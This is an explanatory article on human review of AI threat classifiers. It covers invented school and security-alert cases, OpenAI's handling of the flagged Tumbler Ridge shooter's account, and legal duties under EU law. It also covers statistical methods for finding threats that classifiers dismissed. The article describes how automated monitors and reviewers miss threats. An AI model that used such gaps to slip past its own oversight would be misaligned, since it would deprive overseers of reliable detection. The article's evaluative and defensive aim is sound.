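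Earlier messages identify the two boys and mention an argument between them, and nothing suggests a game or a story. The knife does appear in the chat, but in another student's message about cutting a birthday cake, so it doesn't support the verdict. The model had received only the last 20 messages. Nobody has looked at the boy's own messages, and the software doesn't cover his private phone, so the absence of other threats means little.

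The best harmless explanation is that the boy expects to beat his rival at football. The sports timetable has them playing on opposite sides on Monday, which makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Severity is high. Credibility is uncertain because the report is second-hand and mentions no weapon or plan. Urgency is also high because only the weekend remains.

A trained staff member should therefore speak to the girl that evening, and then to the boy and his parents. The school can apologise for an unnecessary conversation, but it can't undo an arrest. If the boy repeats the threat or could get hold of a weapon, the school should call the police. The flag was useful even though the summary was wrong about the speaker and the knife.

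### A flagged security alert

In a second invented case, a detection tool reports at 2:14 a.m. that an account called "backup-svc" is copying files from a company's server to an outside address. The model labels the activity "malicious" with a confidence of 0.92, cites three events, and recommends disconnecting the server from the network.

The original log confirms that the flagged transfer happened. It shows which account was used, but not who or what was using it, since a backup program and three administrators all have access. The task's label, "approved migration", came from whoever started the transfer, so it doesn't prove that the transfer was approved. Records from earlier nights show that the account sends a backup at about the same time every night, but to a different address.

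Two of the cited events show the transfer. The third is irrelevant because it is a failed login on a different server with a similar name. The model also searched for remote logins and found none, but its search covered only the period from midnight onward. The analyst extends the search to the previous evening and finds an administrator's login from an unfamiliar address at 9:40 p.m.

The best harmless explanation is that the company has changed its backup provider. The change records list a new provider, but the destination isn't one of that provider's addresses, so the threat now looks credible. It is also severe, because the files include customer records, and urgent, because the transfer is still running.

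The analyst can block the outside address or isolate the whole server, and each action has its own threshold for acting without a review. If wrongly blocking the address does a tenth as much harm as waiting, blocking it immediately is worthwhile once the probability of a real threat is above about 9%. If wrongly isolating a server that 300 people use does four times as much harm as waiting, the threshold is 80%. The analyst should therefore block the address at once and consult a colleague about isolating the server.

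### Which decisions need a second person

Few organisations can afford two full reviews of every flag. A second person is most valuable where the action is hard to reverse or where a wrong dismissal could cost lives:

| Decision | Who should check it |
|---|---|
| Refer a named person to the police | A second person, beforehand |
| Suspend a student or an employee | A second person, beforehand |
| Isolate a system that many people depend on | A second person, beforehand |
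| Dismiss a flag that mentions a target, a weapon or a date | A second person, before anyone closes it |
| Block an outside address for an hour | One reviewer, with samples checked later |
| Dismiss a low-severity flag after confirming a harmless explanation | One reviewer, with samples checked later |

If the danger is minutes away, the first reviewer should act alone, and the second should check the decision immediately afterwards, while there is still time to call off the response.

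The rule for combining reviewers' opinions matters as much as the number of reviewers. As with two independent readers, requiring everyone to agree before a referral protects innocent people but misses real threats, and requiring a manager to agree as well misses more. A reviewer who believes a threat is real should therefore be able to take a disagreement to a specialist in threat assessment, so that one refusal doesn't block the referral.

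### The account that OpenAI flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 the future Tumbler Ridge attacker described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, which set off automated alerts. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI employees debated whether the posts indicated a real threat. Some urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided not to.

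OpenAI only banned the account. It told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a February 2026 letter that its reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold it had applied. It also told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

The attack, at a school in British Columbia on 10 February 2026, killed eight people and wounded 27, according to Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) afterwards. Once the attacker's name was public, the company found that she had opened a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed. The ban had closed one account but did not stop her from using ChatGPT, and it did not alert anyone who could check on her.

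The classifier had flagged the account, so the outcome depended on the threshold people applied to the flag. A rule that allows referral only when a threat is both credible and imminent can exclude a credible threat with no date attached. The attack came eight months after the flag. A reviewer who judged urgency separately from credibility could have sent a serious but non-urgent case to a police threat-assessment team without asking for an emergency response.

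Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers misread the messages. Sharma (2026), British Columbia's attorney general, refers to "explicit, flagged threats", but the conversations have never become public. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that OpenAI refused the province's request for them.

OpenAI had revised its criteria by the time of the February letter, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. Specialists also help assess difficult cases. The company said it would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. This supports the view that the account was not referred because of the old threshold, although OpenAI made this judgement knowing what the user had gone on to do.

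According to OpenAI's April statement, reviewers first decide whether to dismiss a flag, enforce the usage policies or escalate the case. A small number of cases then go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the level of risk using "structured criteria". OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The statement doesn't list the criteria, so they are hard to compare with the checks above. The risk must still be imminent, although the evidence for that can now be less specific.

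Solomon said that Canadians deserve to know how human reviewers make decisions and how OpenAI applies its thresholds, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he later asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

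British Columbia announced a lawsuit in July and filed it in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leadership refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," according to the filing. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was committed to working with governments and the police. In motions to dismiss dozens of related claims from victims and their families, it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

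OpenAI announced in October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or more than two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no way to check the number. That article and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) both note that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so the total doesn't show how much difference the new criteria made.

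The number of referrals also doesn't show how precise they are. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many led the police to a real danger, how many led to nothing, and how many remain unresolved. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include what the company calls relevant data.

### Wrongful referrals and privacy

With a lower threshold, a company catches more threats but also sends the police to more innocent people. If a company with 500 million users wrongly referred one user in a million each quarter, it would give the police 500 wrong names a quarter. Storyboard18 reports that critics fear such referrals could bring armed officers to innocent people's homes.

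In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab opposes a legal duty to report. People ask chatbots for help with crime novels and role-play, and vent about their lives. Professionals who assess threats also consider psychiatric history, criminal history and access to weapons, and a chatbot company sees little of this. A company that faced penalties for silence would report ambiguous messages to protect itself, leaving the police to sort out the false positives. Users who feared a police report might also stop discussing painful thoughts.

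Diab notes that the police already knew the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Officers had visited her home several times over her mental health and had seized firearms there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. This weakens the claim that one call would have prevented the attack, because the authorities had already faced serious warnings. But a referral might still have helped, because OpenAI had the messages and the police knew about the guns, and neither had all the evidence needed to judge credibility.

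Much depends on what the police do after a referral. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* reports that a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend, and that OpenAI alerted the FBI. Sheriff's deputies then visited the woman, who gave them screenshots of threatening messages and said he had kept contacting her after she blocked him. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation without a felony conviction.

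The man told ChatGPT that he owned firearms, but his lawyer said he owned none. Deputies who relied on the chat alone would have believed a claim that may have been false and missed the stronger evidence on the woman's phone. The case also raises a question about urgency, because the man began writing about killing her in March but the sheriff's office didn't receive the records until May.

The Brazilian case is less clear. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT* reports that police arrested a man after receiving a warning through the FBI. Investigators believed he planned to kill his eight-year-old son by the following day. They found bottles of unidentified substances and a noose at his home. He denied any intention to hurt the boy, and his lawyer called the chats meaningless. Because of delays in the investigation, a court released him after 54 days, with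 electronic monitoring and a ban on contacting his son. Prosecutors had filed no charges by then, so this could be a prevented murder or a wrongful detention.

In both cases the police received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies, so officers couldn't tell whether the user had announced a plan unprompted or was answering a question as part of a story. A company that refers a user to the police should include the replies around the flagged messages, even though this discloses more of a private conversation.

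Reviewers can also wrongly clear a user. A lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* alleges that OpenAI's tools flagged a man's account over "mass casualty weapons", and that the company suspended his access but restored it after a human review. Police later arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats. These allegations are also unproven.

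Lawmakers can draw on the existing rules for therapists. In California, a patient told his therapist that he would kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff, and then did so. After the resulting court case, most American states adopted a duty to warn or protect. According to Lawfare, the duty is mandatory in 29 states, 17 states allow therapists to disclose a threat but don't require it, and four have no such rule.

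Fortune (2026) points out limits to the comparison with therapists. A therapist sees dozens of patients while a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, and violent messages often name no target. A duty that began when a company learned of a threat could also encourage it to monitor less. But *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues that without rules, the public depends on each provider's choices, and it suggests American child-protection law, which already makes providers report certain material, as a model for threats.

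The effect of any duty to report would depend heavily on its wording. Emily Laidlaw, who researches cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, says in Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". CKOM reports that she also expected a legal minimum to differ little from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If she is right, a law that repeated the "credible and imminent" test might not have led to a referral in June 2025. A duty to send serious but non-urgent cases to trained assessors would do more, although Diab warns that an intermediary agency would still depend on companies scanning private conversations.

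### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

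These duties do not apply yet. The main group was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain systems in education, employment and policing. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery, it is 2 August 2028.

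Article 14 probably doesn't cover most security triage. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats is more likely to be covered, because the annex includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

Whether Annex III of the EU AI Act covers a threat-flagging system depends on who uses it and why. The annex covers some systems that the police use to assess a person's risk of offending, and systems that classify emergency calls. It does not clearly cover systems that a chat company uses to screen its own users. Its entry on student monitoring concerns prohibited behaviour during tests, so it may not cover software that scans students' messages for threats.

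Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and to a wider range of organisations. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically dismissing an employee or reporting a user to the police would very likely count as such a decision, while automatically blocking an unknown internet address rarely would. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A separate directive governs automated decisions by the police.

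A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person reviews it. European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

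In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it when deciding about a person. The same reasoning might apply to a threat score that reviewers almost always follow, although the court was ruling on credit.

### Reviewers who can overrule the model

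Reviewers can catch errors only if they have enough time, information and authority. Time is the easiest of these to measure. In the worked example with about 1,010 flags a day, two reviewers on eight-hour shifts would have 57 seconds per flag, enough to open a message and read a few lines around it, but not to check a timetable or call a witness. An organisation with so few reviewers should either rank the flags or admit that most of them receive only a first look.

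Reviewers also need access to the source conversation. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see of a user's information, for good privacy reasons, but a reviewer who can't open the earlier conversation can't tell a novelist from a person making plans. One compromise is to show the flagged exchange first and let the reviewer open more of the conversation after recording a reason. Auditors can then use the log of those reasons to detect unnecessary reading.

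It is harder for outsiders to tell who has the authority to make a referral. If British Columbia's allegation is true, OpenAI's reviewers could recommend a referral but couldn't make one. Requiring senior approval may prevent rash referrals, but an organisation that does so should record each recommendation a manager rejects and the reason. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, says in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

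An organisation can detect review in name only by tracking how often reviewers overrule the model. When 99% of flags are false, as in the worked example, a reviewer who confirms most of them can't be checking much. The same confirmation rate might be reasonable for a very precise classifier, so the organisation also needs to test reviewers with seeded cases whose answers it already knows.

A reviewer must also be able to stop a response that has already begun. In October 2025 an image-recognition camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. District safety staff checked the alert and cancelled it, but the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived and handcuffed the 16-year-old at gunpoint. The system was not a language model, but the same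 failure could happen with any flag. Every cancellation should go to everyone who received the original alert. One named person should also confirm that nobody has called the police or, if someone has, tell the police directly that the alert was false.

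## Finding the threats that were dismissed

The checks above all start from a flag, so they can't catch a threat that the model dismissed. An organisation's ordinary records don't reveal these threats either. In the worked example, the classifier flags 9.5 of the 10 threats the service carries each day. If the service carried 20 threats and the classifier still flagged 9.5, its recall would be under 50% instead of 95%, but reviewers would see the same queue. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to look among the 99,000 messages that the classifier dismissed. Retraining the model on reviewers' decisions doesn't solve the problem, because those decisions cover only flagged messages.

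### Checking a random sample

The simplest method is to have a person check a random sample of the dismissed items. If a share *q* of the dismissed items are threats, the chance that *n* random checks find none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A team that checks *n* items and finds no threat can therefore be 95% confident that *q* is below 3/*n*.

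Suppose a classifier dismisses 100,000 items and a team checks 3,000 of them without finding a threat. The share of threats among the dismissed items could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so up to 100 threats may remain. If the classifier correctly flagged 95 threats in the same period, its recall could be anywhere from 49% to 100%. If one of the 3,000 items were a threat, the best estimate would be 33 missed threats, with an upper limit of about 158.

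The share *q* is called the false omission rate. When threats are rare, it is much smaller than the false-negative rate, because its denominator is the number of dismissed items rather than the number of threats. In this example, even a false omission rate of 0.1% could mean that the classifier missed half of the threats.

Random sampling also takes a lot of reviewer time when threats are rare. In a month, the classifier in the worked example flags 285 threats and dismisses about 3 million messages. To show with 95% confidence that its recall was at least 90%, reviewers would have to check about 280,000 dismissed messages and find no threats. At one minute each, that would take more than 4,600 hours.

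The 3/*n* rule assumes that reviewers recognise every threat they check. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to 3/(0.8*n*), or 125 threats in the example with 3,000 checks. Reviewers may do worse on dismissed items, because people miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare and tend to trust the model's "harmless" verdict. Mixing flagged items into the sample and hiding the model's verdicts should reduce both problems.

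Nath and colleagues checked a classifier this way for their study of cybersecurity forums. They had GPT-4.1-mini sort 1,310 Reddit threads by relevance, using only the title and opening post. It labeled 80 relevant and 1,230 irrelevant. The researchers read all 80 and rejected four, so precision was 95%. They also read a random 50 of the 1,230 and judged all 50 irrelevant.

By the 3/*n* rule, up to 6% of the dismissed threads, or about 74, could still have been relevant. In that case, the model found only about half of the relevant threads. The true number missed is probably much lower. Before the full run, the researchers had labelled 100 random threads by hand, and the model had missed none of the relevant ones. If the model dismissed about 94 of those, and none of them were also in the later sample of 50, the two checks together lower the limit to about 26. Missing 26 threats of violence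 would be a serious failure, even though a few missing threads would hardly change a survey of opinions.

### Sampling where misses are more likely

A team can find more missed threats with the same number of checks by concentrating on doubtful items, such as those that scored just below the threshold for a flag. It then has to correct for the uneven sampling. If group *h* contains *N*ₕ dismissed items, and reviewers check *n*ₕ of them and find *k*ₕ threats, then

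estimated misses = Σₕ *N*ₕ*k*ₕ / *n*ₕ

With 3,000 checks on 100,000 dismissed messages, the result might look like this:

| Score | Dismissed | Checked | Threats found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 20 |
| Lower | 95,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 (up to 285) |

If those 20 threats were the only ones among the 100,000 messages, a purely random sample of 3,000 would have had a 54% chance of containing none of them. The eight threats the reviewers found are also useful examples of what the model gets wrong.

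The drawback, shown in the bottom row, is that checking only 1,000 low-scoring messages leaves a 3/*n* limit of 285 threats for that group. A veiled threat that the model confidently classifies as harmless would be in that group, and the reviewers would probably not see it. A team should therefore keep checking some low-scoring messages.

A SOC can also choose which dismissals to check based on how the model investigated them. Across the five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues compared, cases the model dismissed without finding any records made up 21% of all dismissals but 35% of the missed attacks. Checking more of these cases would find missed attacks faster than checking dismissals at random.

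The sample should cover every stage at which an item can be dismissed. If a keyword filter discards messages before they reach the model, or the software treats a model's refusal as "no threat", the sample should include a separate group for each.

### Planting test cases

Planted threats can test the classifier as well as its reviewers. The team sends invented threats through the whole system, starting before any filter, and counts how many it flags:

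estimated recall = planted threats flagged / planted threats

If the system flags 46 of 50 planted threats, its estimated detection rate is 92%, with a 95% range of about 81% to 97%. This method works however rare real threats are, because the team decides how many to plant. In a security operations center (SOC), the equivalent of a planted threat is a simulated attack. Canale tested a design that replaces occasional audits with continuous simulated attacks.

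The estimate applies only to threats like the planted ones. People who write test cases tend to use threats they already know about, and the developers have probably adjusted the system to catch those. Canale's system, for example, found 61% of attacks overall but only 17% of those from types he had held out of tuning. Someone who hasn't seen the prompt or the detection rules should therefore write some of the cases, preferably based on real incidents elsewhere.

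### Looking back from confirmed incidents

Some threats come to light without the classifier, for instance because a victim complains, the police call, or stolen data appears for sale. The team can then search its records for what the classifier did with the related messages or alerts:

estimated recall = incidents the classifier had flagged / incidents discovered by other means

If 20 incidents came to light this way and the classifier had flagged 14 of them, its estimated recall is 70%, with a range of about 48% to 85%. The team must leave out incidents that it discovered only because of a flag, since the classifier caught all of those and including them would inflate the estimate.

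The main advantage of this method is that it uses real threats. It can also reveal failures that no test of the triage stage would show, such as the lack of any network alert for the four attacks in Illinois. But the method is slow, and it counts only threats that someone eventually noticed. A person who planned an attack and gave up, or an intruder who was never detected, doesn't appear in the figures. A small organisation may also have too few incidents to calculate a useful rate, although each one can still show how a threat was missed.

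### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many threats two detectors missed. If one detector finds *n*₁ real threats, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* threats appear in both sets, then

estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

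Suppose an LLM classifier finds 20 threats, a separate detector finds 15, and 12 threats are on both lists. The LLM found 80% of the other detector's threats. If it also found 80% of all threats, there are 25 in total. The two detectors found 23 between them, so both missed about two. A person must first confirm which flags are real, but this takes far fewer checks than random sampling because reviewers read only flagged items.

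The formula assumes that the detectors are independent, so the LLM is just as likely to catch a threat the other detector missed as one the other detector found. This assumption is often wrong because both detectors find the same obvious threats. For example, the service might actually have had 40 threats, 25 plainly worded and 15 veiled. If the detectors independently found 80% and 60% of the plain ones and none of the veiled ones, they would produce exactly the counts above. The estimate would still be 25, and the team would believe it had missed two threats when it had missed 17.

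ALERT-BENCH shows how large this dependence can be, because the true answers were known. If the five approaches had made independent errors at their measured rates, all five would have missed about nine of the same 225 attack alerts. In fact, all five missed 26, and 20 of those came from the same WordPress scan. The approaches used the same model and search tools, so detectors that work differently might have fewer misses in common. User reports, a traditional classifier or a different source of logs would make a better second detector than another LLM reading the same transcript.

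The estimate is too high when detectors specialise in different threats, because they overlap less than independent detectors would. It is also unstable when the overlap is small. If *m* were 6 instead of 12, the estimated total would double to 50.

### When to measure again

A measured recall applies only to the system and the kind of input that were tested. The team should test again before it changes the model version, the prompt, the temperature, the number of votes or the threshold for a flag. It should also test again when the input changes, for example with a new log source, a new speech recogniser or users who write in another language.

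A change in input can be as damaging as a change of model. Canale tested a malware detector that reads a file's raw bytes and is not an LLM. It caught 99.9% of the malware while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless files. He then tested it on harmless programs built with a set of Microsoft tools that he had left out of its training. It scored so many of these programs as dangerous that it caught no malware at any threshold that kept false positives to 1% or less.

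Recall can also fall as a company grows. In Canale's simulation, a company with ten times as many machines and people had half the recall when analysts could still handle only ten false positives a day. The detectors were the same, but there was more harmless activity to take up the analysts' limited time.

The best way to compare an old and a new version is to run both on the same items and count the verdicts that changed. Suppose the new version misses 12 known threats that the old one caught, and catches 3 that the old one missed. If neither version were better, each of those 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only 3.5% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which Tsegai and colleagues used to compare their approaches. It detects smaller differences than comparing two recall figures does, because both versions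 are tested on the same easy and hard cases.

The team should run each version on every item several times, at the settings it will use, because a single changed verdict may be chance. The test set should also include threats that nobody used while adjusting the prompt. Once developers have corrected the prompt to catch a missed threat, catching it again shows only that the correction worked, so the team needs a steady supply of new threats.

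### What the records must contain

None of these methods works if the system deletes what it dismisses. A later audit also requires enough detail to show why the model dismissed an item. Besides the full input, the model version, the settings and the original answer, the system should record:

- anything that the software cut or filtered out of the input beforehand
- the threshold for a flag
- every search, with its time range and results
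- the confidence score, and what the software did with the verdict
- any later human decision and the reason for it
- whether the item was part of a check, and how likely it was to be chosen

The last item makes it possible to correct for uneven sampling. A proper record of searches distinguishes a search that failed from one that ran and found nothing. ALERT-BENCH keeps the server's error message when a search fails and an empty result when it finds nothing, which is how Tsegai and colleagues discovered that GPT-4.1 tended to treat empty searches as evidence of safety. They could reconstruct every verdict from the records of 6,235 investigations, and a separately written program identified the same investigations as having found any evidence. In AIDA, the system can add entries to the record but never overwrite them, so a reviewer can see the model's earlier conclusions after it revises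 them.

Keeping this much data intrudes on people's privacy, because nearly all dismissed messages are harmless private conversations. An organisation could delete most of them after a few weeks and keep a random sample for longer. But an incident may happen months after the related messages, as the Tumbler Ridge attack did, and by then the organisation would probably have deleted the messages it needed to review.

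### Error rates that companies publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services, except most small ones, to report at least once a year on how they moderate content. Under Article 15, a company that uses automated moderation must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) objected that "accuracy" was too vague. They argued that accuracy in the literal sense is unsuitable when violations are rare, and that the law didn't specify which data to measure it on or who decides the right answer.

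The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made the reports more uniform. Companies have had to use its templates since July 2025, and must report accuracy, precision and recall and describe how they calculated them. However, the instructions tell companies to give these figures "for automatically removed content". Companies cannot calculate recall from removed content alone, because the items they missed are still online. The Commission lists the false-negative rate and the false omission rate only as examples of further measures that companies may describe.

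Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the overall figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. They cover all kinds of moderation, not just threats:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
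| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook could report perfect accuracy while missing nearly half of the violations, presumably because almost all posts are harmless. Taken literally, YouTube's figure means its systems missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violations. It seems more likely that YouTube calculated recall in an unusual way, especially as it reported almost 100% for advertisements.

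TikTok's recall probably leaves out violations that nobody found. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. These figures match the recall and precision in the table. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives a similar figure of 94.1% for the first half of 2026, but describes it as the share of removed uploads that automated systems took down without review. If TikTok calculated its recall the same way, the figure excludes violations that stayed online. Suppose automation removed 938 videos, moderators removed 62, and another 500 violating videos stayed online unnoticed. The reported recall would be 93.8%, but the automated system's true recall would be 62.5%.

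There are other reasons to be cautious about the reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions, such as removals, on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but entered only 170,000 in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages, so low recall in one language could go unnoticed on the other platforms.

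OpenAI's published descriptions contain little about the content its systems miss. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions human oversight meant to reduce "erroneous or disproportionate outcomes", but gives no error rate or definition of an error, and refers readers to separate data files for the official figures. In the written part of its report for 2024, OpenAI described a new moderation model as 42% better on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure summarises precision across levels of recall. A rise from 0.50 to 0.71 would be an improvement of about 42%, as would a rise from 0.60 to 0.85, so the percentage doesn't show how much the model missed. OpenAI also said that human raters periodically check its systems' outputs, but not how many outputs they check or whether those outputs include dismissed items.

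Complaints give outsiders only a partial view of errors. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses the number of appeals and their success rate to look for wrongful removals by Meta, but people rarely appeal when a system wrongly leaves something online. The Commission's templates do count complaints from users who reported content and disagreed when the platform took no action. Those complaints can reveal misses, but not threats that no user reported, such as one typed privately to a chatbot.

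A company could let readers check its recall by publishing how many dismissed items it examined, how it chose them and how many violations it found. Readers could then calculate the limit on missed threats. OpenAI will soon have to report more often, because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Services in that category must publish reports at least every six months.
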